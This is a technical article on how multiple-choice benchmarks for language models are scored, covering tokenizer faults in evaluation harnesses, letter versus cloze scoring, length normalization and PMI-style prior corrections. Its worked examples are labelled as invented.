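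Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, kept HELM's rule that the model must write the letter, because some APIs, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, didn't return token probabilities. Claude 3 answered in full sentences despite the worked examples, so they had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Of the 25 models they tested, 18 scored within 2 points of the developer's published score. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by as much as 5.0 points for Claude 2.1, whereas 13 of the 17 open models scored slightly higher. Mai and Liang point out that developers sometimes used more elaborate prompts or internal versions of their models, so the scoring rule is only one possible cause.

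### Faults where the prompt meets the answer

A program set to score the right text can still score the wrong tokens, usually where the prompt ends and the answer begins.

Including or omitting the space before the answer can change the score. Most tokenizers have one token for the letter A by itself and another for A with a space in front of it, and a model treats the two as separate items. Text usually continues with a space after "Answer:", so a program that looks up the letters without the space may find four tiny probabilities that have little to do with the question.

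By default, the harness inserts one space between prompt and answer, according to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*. It drops that space when the evaluator applies a chat template, the set of markers that format each turn of a conversation for an instruction-tuned model. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* explains that the space would interfere with the template's own formatting. The harness has done this since version 0.4.6, so the same command can score different tokens than it did in earlier versions. EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.7 list the change as incompatible with earlier releases, particularly for multiple-choice tasks.

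The order of joining and tokenizing also matters. A program can tokenize the prompt and the option separately, then join the two lists of tokens. This is safe only if the tokenizer would divide the joined text in the same way, and Biderman and colleagues warn that most widely used tokenizers don't guarantee this. Alternatively, the program can join the texts first, tokenize the result, and skip as many tokens as the prompt has on its own, treating the rest as the option. But if the tokenizer merges the end of the prompt with the start of the option, this splits the text in the wrong place. In the extreme case, the option has no tokens left and its log-likelihood is zero, which is higher than that of any real answer.

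LLaMA had this general type of problem. Participants in the thread traced it to how the harness encoded the prompt and its continuation, but one found it strange that only LLaMA models were affected. A plausible explanation is that LLaMA's tokenizer adds a space to the start of every string, while those of Falcon and GPT-NeoX do not. When a space and the letter A are encoded as a separate string, LLaMA's tokenizer can produce a token for a bare space followed by the token for the letter. That sequence would rarely have followed "Answer:" in the training data. A program that read only the first token would do even worse. That token would be the same bare space for all four options, so their probabilities would be equal, and the program would always pick the first option and report a score of about 25%.

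A third fault is a missing start token. Many developers put a special token at the start of every training text, and some models predict poorly without it. EleutherAI's *Pull requests* include a May 2024 proposal to always add this token for Google's Gemma models when they run on vLLM, a program for running models efficiently. If the harness scores a text with no prompt, it supplies a start or end token itself, according to EleutherAI's *lm base class*.

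A prompt with five worked examples sometimes exceeds the length a model accepts, so the program has to cut some of the text. It should cut from the left, which removes an example or two, because cutting from the right removes the question. Even when it cuts correctly, the score can vary with the maximum length, as the evaluator from Meta's team pointed out on the forum.

Typically, such a fault makes one family of models score near chance, or far below its published figures, while others score normally. Running the suspect model through a second program helps locate the fault. LLaMA-65B scored almost the same on HELM and on the original code, which suggested that the fault was in the harness rather than the model. But a score near chance doesn't prove there is a fault, as GPT-NeoX-20B's trouble with the lettered format shows.

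### How far the rankings move

The 2023 comparison covered eight models and changed several things at once. Alzahrani and colleagues, at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, varied one thing at a time for 11 models from the Phi, Yi, Mistral and Llama 2 families. They ran all of MMLU without worked examples under lettered, hybrid and cloze scoring, and divided the text scores by length. These are seven of the models, with accuracy in percent and the rank among all 11 in brackets:

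| Model | Letters | Hybrid | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4 (1) | 59.5 (1) | 49.3 (1) |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4 (2) | 55.1 (2) | 48.7 (2) |
| Yi-6B | 61.1 (3) | 44.9 (4) | 42.4 (8) |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 (5) | 42.9 (6) | 45.7 (4) |
| phi-2 | 54.5 (6) | 38.5 (9) | 40.7 (10) |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1 (9) | 43.9 (5) | 44.1 (5) |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 (11) | 37.8 (10) | 40.8 (9) |

The top two models keep their places, and most of the movement is in the middle. Of the 55 pairs among the eleven models, 8 change order between letters and hybrid scoring, and 13 between letters and cloze scoring, based on the published accuracies. Some of the cloze reversals mean little, since the bottom three models are within 0.4 points of each other, but Yi-6B's fall from third to eighth is well beyond sampling error. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that such models may have adapted to the benchmark's usual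 style, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

The paper measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It defines a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but the values it reports match the ordinary coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. The value for cloze scoring is 0.527, which means that about a quarter of the pairs swapped. Reading it on the rescaled version would wrongly suggest that nearly half did.

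Its abstract reports ranking changes of up to eight positions. This figure comes from an experiment that put every correct answer at the same letter. When that letter was B, Llama 2 7B Chat rose from tenth to second. The jump was even larger for A, where Llama 2 7B rose from last place to first with a score of 66.4%. The same model scored 23.4% when every correct answer was at D. These experiments show strong position preferences, but no real benchmark puts all its correct answers at one letter.

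Random reordering is closer to practice. Alzahrani and colleagues tested it on three MMLU subjects, after checking that no option referred to another by its letter. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, and about 12 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order. Chance could explain much of this, because the three subjects contain only 300 questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 3 points, and five of the models had started within 4 points of each other. In another test, on all of MMLU, they shuffled the options but kept each one's letter, and only three pairs swapped. That test excludes the effect of any preference for particular letters, so the two results don't conflict.

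The choice of answer labels can affect accuracy. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced A to D with $, &, # and @, all 11 models lost accuracy. Llama 2 70B Chat dropped by only 2 points, but phi-2 fell from 54.5% to 31.9% and Llama 2 7B from 41.8% to 26.2%.

They recommend hybrid scoring instead of letters because it makes a model's success depend less on the position of the correct answer. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation of its success rate across the four letters fell from 16.1 points to 3.5. The evidence that hybrid scoring makes rankings more stable is weaker. With hybrid scoring, shuffling the options in the 300-question set disturbed the ranking about as much as it had with letters, and accuracy on the full test fell by 4 to 17 points. In *MMLU evaluation setting*, a member of a Hugging Face data team told jordane95 that a related rule, scoring the letter plus the full text,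 had generally worked worse than either letters or cloze scoring. Hybrid scoring is a reasonable second measurement for a model with a strong letter preference, but there is little reason to make it the standard for models that handle letters well.

### Checks to run

Before a full run, an evaluator should look at what the model will receive. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* describes the relevant settings. `--limit` restricts the run to a few questions, `--write_out` prints the first prompts, `--log_samples` saves every input and output, and `--show_config` displays the complete task settings. A separate command, `lm-eval validate`, tests a task file's syntax and fills in its templates with sample data. None of the listed checks covers whether the right tokens are scored.

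To check which text is scored, the evaluator should convert the tokens of a few scored answers back into text. Each letter should be a single token with the expected space, and there should be one start token if the model needs it. It also helps to add up the probabilities of the four letters, which come to 0.55 in the invented example above. If the sum is close to zero on most questions, either the program is reading the wrong tokens or the model isn't answering with a letter. The evaluator can usually tell which by looking at the most probable token.

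Evaluators can also test the program by including the question and its correct answer among the worked examples. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models readily copy the answer, so a near-chance score from a capable model suggests a fault in the program. Evaluators should also reproduce a known score for a model of the same family before trusting a new score.

Reading the task file does not replace these checks. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* shows an old-style file beside a shorter new one and describes the result as the same. But the old file appears to name the option texts as the answers to score, while EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* shows the new format ending in a letter. Anyone who uses the guide to convert a task should compare the scored texts before and after.

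### Details to report

The harness alone offers MMLU with lettered, cloze and generated-answer scoring. UK AI Security Institute's *MMLU* offers two more set-ups, one without examples for instruction-tuned models and one with five examples for base models. A published score therefore needs to come with:

- **The program and its exact version.** EleutherAI's *Releases* record a change to prompts and answer extraction that moved one model from 0% to 42% on a reasoning test.
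- **The task and its version number.** Version 1 of the harness's MMLU task brought in letter scoring, and version 2 restored a missing line break.
- **The complete prompt**, with the worked examples in order and any system instruction or chat template. Biderman and colleagues regard this as necessary but not sufficient, and they also ask for the evaluation code.
- **The exact scored text**, including any space in front of it, and any correction for length or prior preference. For generated answers, the report should give the extraction rule instead.
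- **The maximum prompt length**, and which end the program cuts when a prompt is too long.

Most of this fits in a sentence, such as "LM Evaluation Harness 0.4.12, MMLU task version 2, five examples, no chat template, letters A to D scored with a leading space, no correction", with a link to the saved prompts.

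## Correcting for the length of the answers

Evaluators who score letters don't need to correct for length, because every letter is a single token. With cloze and hybrid scoring, they usually divide each answer's log-likelihood by its length, but they disagree about whether to count tokens, characters or bytes. The division often overcorrects, turning a preference for short answers into a preference for long ones.

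### The formulas

As before, *x* is the prompt and *y* is an option.

| Score | Formula | Two options tie when |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $\log P(y \mid x)$ | the model finds both texts equally probable as a whole |
| Token-normalized | $\log P(y \mid x) \,/\, \text{tokens in } y$ | their average log-probability per token is the same |
| Character-normalized | $\log P(y \mid x) \,/\, \text{characters in } y$ | their average log-probability per character is the same |
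| Byte-normalized | $\log P(y \mid x) \,/\, \text{bytes in } y$ | their average log-probability per byte is the same |

The raw score is the probability that a reply sampled from the model begins with the option, whatever comes next. The probability of the reply "water would make it worse, so use a lid" therefore counts toward the score of "water". EleutherAI's blog post on these rules describes the raw score less precisely, as the probability that the reply contains the option. The raw score suits an evaluator who wants to know which option the model is most likely to write, but it is less suited to a test of knowledge, because the length of an answer doesn't affect whether it is true.

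Token normalization assumes that every token of a good answer should have about the same log-probability. OpenAI used it for most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper. Character normalization assumes a constant log-probability per character instead. Meta used it as the default for its Llama models, and Hugging Face's leaderboard used it for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

Plain English text has as many bytes as characters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. If all the options are in Cyrillic, counting bytes instead of characters roughly halves every score and rarely changes the order. The two methods can rank the options differently when the options mix scripts. If one option is "Microsoft" and the other three are Ukrainian names, counting bytes makes the Ukrainian options longer and raises their scores.

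The harness's labels for these scores have changed. In EleutherAI's post, "acc" is accuracy under the raw score and "acc_norm" is accuracy under the byte-normalized score. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the current code divides by characters for "acc_norm" and by bytes for a separate measure, "acc_bytes". The difference hardly matters for a test in English, but a multilingual comparison should state which normalization it used.

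### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The question is what to use to put out a small grease fire in a pan, and the correct answer is a metal lid. The character counts include the space before each option.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | Raw score | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1 | 6 | **−2.4** | −2.40 | −0.400 |
| a metal lid (correct) | 3 | 12 | −6.3 | −2.10 | −0.525 |
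| a wet T-shirt | 5 | 14 | −7.5 | **−1.50** | −0.536 |
| a large electric fan | 4 | 21 | −7.6 | −1.90 | **−0.362** |

The raw score picks water, which the model gives about fifty times the probability of the lid. The token score picks the T-shirt, which has the most tokens, and the character score picks the fan, which has the most characters. All three rules use the same model probabilities, but none picks the lid, which is the correct answer, so an evaluator who tried all three would mark the model wrong each time.

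Counting the leading space towards an option's length can change the result. Gu and colleagues specify in OLMES that it should be counted. Suppose that "ice" has a log-likelihood of −3.0 and a twelve-character option has −10.0. Without the space, the per-character scores are −1.00 and −0.83, so the longer option wins. With it, they are −0.75 and −0.77, so "ice" wins, because one extra character changes the score of a three-letter word much more than that of a twelve-character option.

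### Why the tokenizer matters

EleutherAI objects to token normalization because it depends on the tokenizer. Two models could assign the same log-likelihood to every text and still get different token-normalized scores if one splits the texts into more tokens. According to the post, this is why the harness doesn't report the token-normalized score.

A change of tokenizer can change which option has the highest per-token score, because it does not lengthen all the options in the same proportion. If it did, the difference in units between models would not matter, since each model's options are compared only with each other, and one model's −1.50 per token is never compared with another model's −1.90.

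A change of tokenizer can lengthen one option and leave another unchanged. In the grease-fire example, the T-shirt has five tokens because the tokenizer splits "T-shirt" into three. If a second model has a single token for the word and gives every option the same log-likelihood as before, the T-shirt has three tokens and a score of −2.50, and the fan wins with −1.90. If a third model instead splits both "metal" and "lid" in two, the lid has five tokens and a score of −1.26, and this model gets the point even though it gives every option the same log-likelihood as the other two models do.

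So the reply removes only part of the problem. The effect is probably small when the options are common English words, which most tokenizers encode as single tokens. It should be larger for names, numbers, chemical terms and languages that are rare in the tokenizer's training data.

### Why division often goes too far

A simple model of an answer's cost shows why division can overshoot. Suppose that an option's log-likelihood has two parts: a fixed cost *a* for choosing this answer over all the others, and a running cost *c* for each of the *L* tokens needed to spell it out:

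$$\log P(y \mid x) = -a - cL \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{L} = -\frac{a}{L} - c$$

Two equally good answers have the same *a*, but the raw score favours the shorter one because of the term *cL*. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces *cL* to the constant *c*, but it also spreads *a* over more tokens in the longer answer, which favours that answer. With *a* = 4 and *c* = 0.5, an answer of two tokens has a raw score of −5.0 and one of eight tokens has −8.0. After division, the scores are −2.5 and −1.0. Neither method gives the two answers equal scores, and division would do so only if *a* were zero.

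Real texts often resemble this model, because the first words of an answer settle most of what follows. *LBR* (2026) describes the same problem in recommendation systems that use a language model to generate item names. Longer names often contain a higher share of "easy" tokens, but length normalization treats all tokens as equally informative. In the paper's tests, normalization could tilt the recommendations towards items with long names, and even a very mild version sometimes reduced accuracy. Omitting normalization brought back the preference for short names.

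Hybrid scoring is an extreme case because nearly all of an answer's log-likelihood comes from its first few tokens, so dividing by length mainly favors longer answers. Two sets of MMLU results fit this explanation. Biderman and colleagues used the raw score for their hybrid test, while Alzahrani and colleagues divided by length. The two teams' letter scores for Mistral-7B are only one point apart, but its hybrid score is 48.3% without division and 42.9% with it. For Llama 2 7B, the letter scores also nearly agree, and the hybrid score is 2.0 points higher without division. The prompts may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

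*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, reporting that length normalization frequently over-corrects and introduces a bias towards longer answers. How much each rule favours short or long answers depends on the distribution of option lengths. This may be because an answer's score includes a fixed penalty as well as one that grows with length. If the options are all about the same length, the raw score is fair and dividing by length changes little. If they are whole sentences, the penalty that grows with length is large compared with the fixed one, and division should come fairly close to cancelling the effect of length. If they range from one word to five, the fixed penalty dominates and division is likely to over-correct.

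Oostermeijer proposes a replacement called Bayesian accuracy. It starts from an explicit prior over answer length, which is the probability of each length before the evaluator looks at the options' wording. It combines this prior with the model's probabilities to get a posterior probability for each option. This removes linear length effects, in which every extra unit of length lowers an option's score by the same amount. The method needs no further runs of the model. Across benchmarks and different numbers of worked examples, it consistently showed less length bias than either raw or length-normalized accuracy.

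That is a good reason to try it, but reducing length bias doesn't by itself make a test more valid, since random guessing has no length bias.

Removing a linear effect also can't correct every question. A cruder correction with a similar aim adds a fixed bonus to the log-likelihood for every token. In the grease-fire example, water wins if the bonus is below 1.275 per token, and the T-shirt wins if it is higher. With a bonus per character, the choice changes from water to the fan as the bonus grows. No bonus of either kind makes the lid win, because a shorter or longer option always scores higher. The error here is in the probabilities, and an evaluator who kept adjusting the length correction until the lid won would be fitting the rule to the answer key.

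### Four rules on 15 models

Gu and colleagues compared the rules on a larger scale, running 15 base models on ten benchmarks with cloze scoring. They computed raw, token-normalized, character-normalized and PMI scores. The PMI score subtracts the option's log-likelihood after a neutral prompt from the raw score. They then picked one rule per benchmark for OLMES.

| Benchmark | Rule in OLMES | Models for which it was best | Closest rival | Average gap from the best rule, points |
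|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | PMI | 10 | character, 5 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | character | 13 | no other above 1 | 0.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | raw | 7 | character, 7 | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | PMI | 8 | character, 5 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | character | 15 | – | 0.0 |
| MMLU | character | 7 | PMI, 8 | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | PMI | 15 | – | 0.0 |
| PIQA | character | 7 | token, 7 | 0.2 |
| Social IQa | character | 13 | no other above 1 | 0.1 |

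The tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, gives the same result under every rule. Each question is a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it. The evaluator puts each candidate into the gap and scores the rest of the sentence, which is the same text both times, so every rule picks the same candidate.

Character normalization was the best rule for all 15 models on HellaSwag, where the options are endings of a passage. This agrees with the idea that dividing by length works best on longer texts. The raw score was the best rule for at most one model on every benchmark in the table except BoolQ.

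On BoolQ, "yes" and "no" are single tokens, so the raw and token-normalized scores always choose the same answer. Yet the published table lists seven wins for the raw score and none for the token score. Evidently a tie was counted as a win for only one of the tied rules, so a zero for the token score doesn't always mean that it did worse.

The last column compares the chosen rule with whichever of the four was best for each model. The largest gap is 1.1 points, so the OLMES choices score nearly as well as the best available. The choice of rule could still make a large difference, since a bad rule could be much further behind.

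Published scores on ARC-Challenge give an idea of how much further. The papers that introduced Llama 2 and OLMo both used cloze scoring without worked examples, but the Llama 2 paper divided by characters and the OLMo paper used PMI. Accuracy in percent:

| Model | Character-normalized | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| MPT-7B | 42.6 | 46.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 42.4 | 47.5 |

Llama 2 leads Falcon by 3.5 points in one paper and 1.0 in the other, and the order of MPT and Falcon reverses. Differences in the prompts may explain some of this. The paper that introduced Falcon reports a score of 44.5% for it, probably also with division by characters. That is 2.1 points above Falcon's score in the Llama 2 paper.

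### The extra letter in "yes"

Some models did slightly better on BoolQ with character normalization than with the raw score. Gu and colleagues call this an accident, because "yes" has one more character than "no".

With the leading space, "yes" has four characters and "no" has three. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.50 and "yes" a probability of 0.42. The log-likelihoods are −0.693 and −0.868, so "no" has the higher raw score. Dividing by length changes the scores to −0.231 and −0.217, which makes "yes" the answer. If a model answers "no" too often, this shift towards "yes" can raise its accuracy, though the shift is unrelated to the model's comprehension of the passage. In a language where the word for "no" is longer, dividing by length would favor "no" instead.

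Gu and colleagues still chose the raw score for BoolQ. They considered PMI, which would counter a general preference for one of the two words, but rejected it because they thought a model should be able to produce such common words without help.

### Choosing a rule by its score

For most of the other benchmarks, accuracy did influence the choice. Gu and colleagues report that character normalization gave the best scores on three of the five benchmarks where they use it, tied on PIQA, and came second on MMLU. One could object that they picked the rules that make models look good.

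One version of the objection is that an evaluator who tries four rules on the same questions and keeps the best will report a slightly inflated score, through luck. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) makes the related point that researchers have a great deal of freedom in what they report, because results vary with the scoring method. Luck can't explain 15 wins out of 15 on HellaSwag or OpenBookQA, though it could easily explain 10 against 5 on ARC-Challenge or 8 against 7 on MMLU. But OLMES fixes one rule per benchmark for every model, so a developer who follows it can't pick whichever rule gives their model the best score. Any inflation is also limited because there were only four rules to choose from.

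More seriously, the most accurate rule may not be the best measure of knowledge, because benchmarks can contain patterns in the length of their correct answers. Suppose a model has no idea about 400 of 1,000 four-option questions, and the correct option is the longest in 35% of those 400. A rule that steers the model to the longest option whenever it has no idea will get 140 of them right, compared with 100 for random guessing. This raises accuracy by four percentage points without the model knowing anything more. Choosing the rule on one half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half would reduce the risk of picking a rule that scored well by chance, but the length pattern would be present in both halves. The problem extends beyond length. Cho et al. (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, found that both log-likelihood scores and their length-normalized variants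 are vulnerable to superficial features of the options.

Gu and colleagues consider more than accuracy when choosing a rule. They use PMI where the correct answers tend to be unusual phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" rather than "Bathtub". On MMLU, they rejected the rule that won most often because it needs extra computation, and on BoolQ they discounted a gain they could see was accidental. These are sensible reasons, and a fixed rule is much better than a free choice for comparing models. But a rule's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it measures knowledge better, and OLMES doesn't break down the results by answer length, which would settle the question.

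### When models prefer the longer option

These corrections assume that an uncorrected score favours short answers. When the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one, it can favour long ones instead.

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models had to choose which of four descriptions matched a photograph of a bird, dog, aircraft, car or dish of food. GPT-4o rewrote the options of each question in four ways: all long, all short, a short correct answer with long wrong ones, and a long correct answer with short wrong ones.

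Every model tested was biased toward longer options. GPT-4o scored 62.8% on the bird photographs when all the options were short and left out the name of the species. It scored 45.2% when only the wrong options were long and 92.8% when only the correct one was long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a smaller difference, scoring 54.5% when the correct answers were short and 80.0% when they were long.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues then applied length normalization to a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the mild version, they raised the length to the power of 0.1 before dividing by it. Accuracy on the bird photographs, again without species names, in percent:

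| Correction | Correct answer short | Correct answer long | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 93.4 | 66.8 |
| Mild length normalization | 30.5 | 92.2 | 61.7 |
| Full length normalization | 41.9 | 85.8 | 43.9 |

Full normalization raised the score by 15.3 points when the correct answer was short and lowered it by 7.6 when the correct answer was long. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average rises by just under four points. If fewer than about a third of the questions have a short correct answer, the overall score falls. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score could conclude that normalization helps or that it hurts, depending on how the test's writers phrased the answers. Full normalization also raised scores for short correct answers and lowered them for long ones on the dog photographs, and in the versions of both sets that included the names.

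The paper's formula divides an option's log-probability by its length. Because log-probabilities are negative, this should raise the scores of long options and strengthen the models' preference for them, but the results show the opposite. Perhaps the program divided a positive quantity, such as the probability of the option's letter, by the length of its text. The results are good evidence that a length correction can shift accuracy from one kind of question to the other, but they don't show what the printed formula would do.

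Blurring the photographs increased the bias. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell to 11.7% when the correct answer was short but was 83.7% when it was long. Models relied more on length as they could see less, which suggests that length bias distorts scores most on difficult questions and for weak models.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tried reading the answer from the model's earlier layers, where the preference for long options had not yet appeared. Doing this for every question raised accuracy to 45.5% on questions with short correct answers and lowered it to 24.7% on questions with long ones. Accuracy improved in both groups only when they gave the program information about whether the correct answer was the short or the long one, which nobody can know when the model is in use.

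### Tests that avoid the problem

The surest way to deal with length is to write options of equal length. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests what compressed models can report about their own numerical precision, gives all the options the same format, such as "16-bit", and the same number of tokens. Raw and token-normalized scores then rank the options identically, so no length correction is needed. Evaluators should check the token counts for every model, because options of equal length under one tokenizer can be unequal under another. Even when lengths are equal, a model can still score a phrase higher simply because it is more common in the training data.

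In WinoGrande's method, the evaluator puts each option into the prompt and scores the same ending each time. This works for sentences with a gap near the start or in the middle, but it would be hard to apply to most factual questions. For an existing benchmark with options of different lengths, the evaluator has to measure the length bias instead.

### How to diagnose length bias

The evaluator can sort the questions by the length of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones, and compute accuracy separately for each group. This requires no new runs if the program saved the log-likelihoods, because the raw and length-normalized scores all come from the same numbers. These results are invented:

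| The correct option is | Questions | Raw score, % correct | Character-normalized score, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shortest of the four | 250 | 68 | 46 |
| one of the middle two | 500 | 52 | 53 |
| the longest of the four | 250 | 34 | 62 |
| all questions | 1,000 | 51.5 | 53.5 |

Normalization modestly improves the total score, but the group scores show that it replaces a strong preference for short answers with a somewhat weaker preference for long ones. With 250 questions per group, the standard error of a group's score is about three points. The differences here are far too large to be chance, though a difference of five points between two such groups would mean little.

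Different accuracy across the groups doesn't prove a length bias, because questions with long answers may be harder. The wrong answers help distinguish the two explanations. In the invented results, there are 750 questions whose correct option isn't the shortest, and the model gets 405 of them wrong under raw scoring. Each of these questions has three wrong options, one of which is the shortest of the four, so a model with no preference for length would choose the shortest in about a third of its errors, or 135. If it chose the shortest 240 times, difficulty can't be the explanation. The model might still prefer the shortest options for some other reason, such as their use of common words. Rewriting a sample of the questions with options of equal length would test that.

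Comparisons between models need the same breakdown. If one model beats another in all three groups, its lead doesn't depend on the mix of answer lengths in the benchmark. If it leads only where the correct answer is the longest and trails where the correct answer is the shortest, a test with shorter correct answers could reverse the ranking.

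## Correcting for answers the model prefers whatever the question

Even options of equal length can start from unequal positions. Before it reads any question, a model gives a common word such as "water" a much higher probability than "argon". Models can also prefer one class label to another, such as "Positive" to "Negative", or one letter to the other three. A prior correction estimates this preference and subtracts it:

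$$\text{corrected score} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no question})$$

The methods differ in how they estimate the preference they subtract. PMI scoring uses a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". Contextual calibration keeps the whole prompt but replaces the test question with a dummy such as "N/A". PriDe, a method for lettered questions, moves the option texts between letters and measures how much the model still prefers each letter. All of them can raise accuracy a great deal, but a model's preference before it sees the question sometimes reflects knowledge, and subtracting it then makes the score worse.

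### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may reasonably give a high probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. Because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. It does the most harm when the correct option is a rare way of expressing a common idea. In their example, GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

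Their remedy is the PMI score. With *x* for the question and *x*₀ for the neutral prompt, it is

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_0)$$

"Whirlpool bath" is improbable after both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels out. The remaining score is the logarithm of the factor by which the question changes the option's probability. As *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* points out, this factor can exceed one, so it is not a probability.

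Bayes' rule gives another way to read the score. For any consistent set of probabilities,

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

and P(*x*) is the same for every option. The option with the highest PMI score is therefore the one that would make the question most probable if the option came first. A language model's estimates need not obey this rule exactly, since it may be better at predicting text in one order than in the other.

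Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(*y*) without a prompt varied widely, so they used a short text that fits the task as the prompt. This text was "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA and "because" for questions about causes.

Here is the calculation for the invented grease-fire question, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt:

| Option | Log-likelihood after the question | Log-likelihood after "Answer:" | PMI score |
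|---|---|---|---|
| water | −2.4 | −5.4 | 3.0 |
| a metal lid (correct) | −6.3 | −13.3 | **7.0** |
| a wet T-shirt | −7.5 | −12.0 | 4.5 |
| a large electric fan | −7.6 | −13.0 | 5.4 |

The question makes "water" about 20 times more probable and "a metal lid" about 1,100 times more probable, so the corrected score picks the lid. The raw score picks the water, the token-normalized score picks the T-shirt, and the character-normalized score picks the fan, so the four rules give four different answers for the same model.

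The result depends on the neutral prompt. If that prompt mentioned a kitchen, the lid's baseline might be −10.0 instead of −13.3. Its score would then fall to 3.7, and the fan would win if the other figures stayed the same.

The neutral prompt also has to match the format of the test. When the real prompt lists the options, a model gives them a high probability partly because it has just read them, and the baseline should include this effect. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its baseline, which left out the list, was wrong, and that a baseline for three options can't be used for four or six. The choice of rule mattered a great deal in that study, where the scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. PMI was the main rule because it had been chosen in advance, which is better than choosing a rule for its results.

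### Where PMI scoring helps

Holtzman and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 test sets from 13 datasets, without worked examples. PMI scoring gave the best or joint best result on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets, depending on the model. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3, in percent:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Neutral prompt only | Raw | Token-normalized | PMI |
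|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

The "neutral prompt only" column shows how often the answer the model prefers without seeing the question is correct. This figure predicts fairly well where the correction helps. On OpenBookQA, the preferred answer is right much less often than a random guess, and correcting for the preference raises the raw score by 24.8 points. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the preferred answer is right much more often than a random guess, and the correction lowers the score by 4.1 and 10.2 points respectively. COPA doesn't fit the pattern, although the preferred answer there is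 only slightly better than a random guess.

Holtzman and colleagues offer explanations for both failures. GPT-2 generated the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many are on topic but strange in themselves, so natural wording helps identify the right ending. In ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, such as that ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air.

The ARC-Easy result has held up in newer work. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested an English-only model of about a billion parameters and got 71.6% with the raw score, 66.6% with character normalization, 65.7% with token normalization and 61.2% with PMI. The model's lead over a Spanish-only counterpart also varied with the scoring rule, from 4.4 points with PMI to 8.0 with token normalization.

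### Is competition really the cause?

PMI could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to synonyms, so Holtzman and colleagues ran a test that removes the competition between wordings. One COPA question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed the sentences, so the model read "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and scored "the bar closed" both times. Because the scored text is the same for both options, their wordings no longer compete for probability. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, though they mean nearly the same. After the reversal, "the bar closed" scored about −12 with either time.

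Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw and token-normalized scores do worse, but their accuracy figures only weakly support this. Across the eight models, reversing the sentences raised raw accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, while PMI scoring on the original sentences raised it by 2.9. For the largest GPT-3, the reversal lowered raw accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%. These figures may hide some of the benefit of reversing the sentences, because Holtzman and colleagues think the original sentences are more natural.

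Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how large the competition can be. They define it as the total probability of all unlisted wordings that mean the same as one of the options. Nobody can list all those wordings, but together they can't have more probability than the options leave over:

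$$\text{competition} \le 1 - \sum_{\text{options}} P(\text{option} \mid \text{prompt})$$

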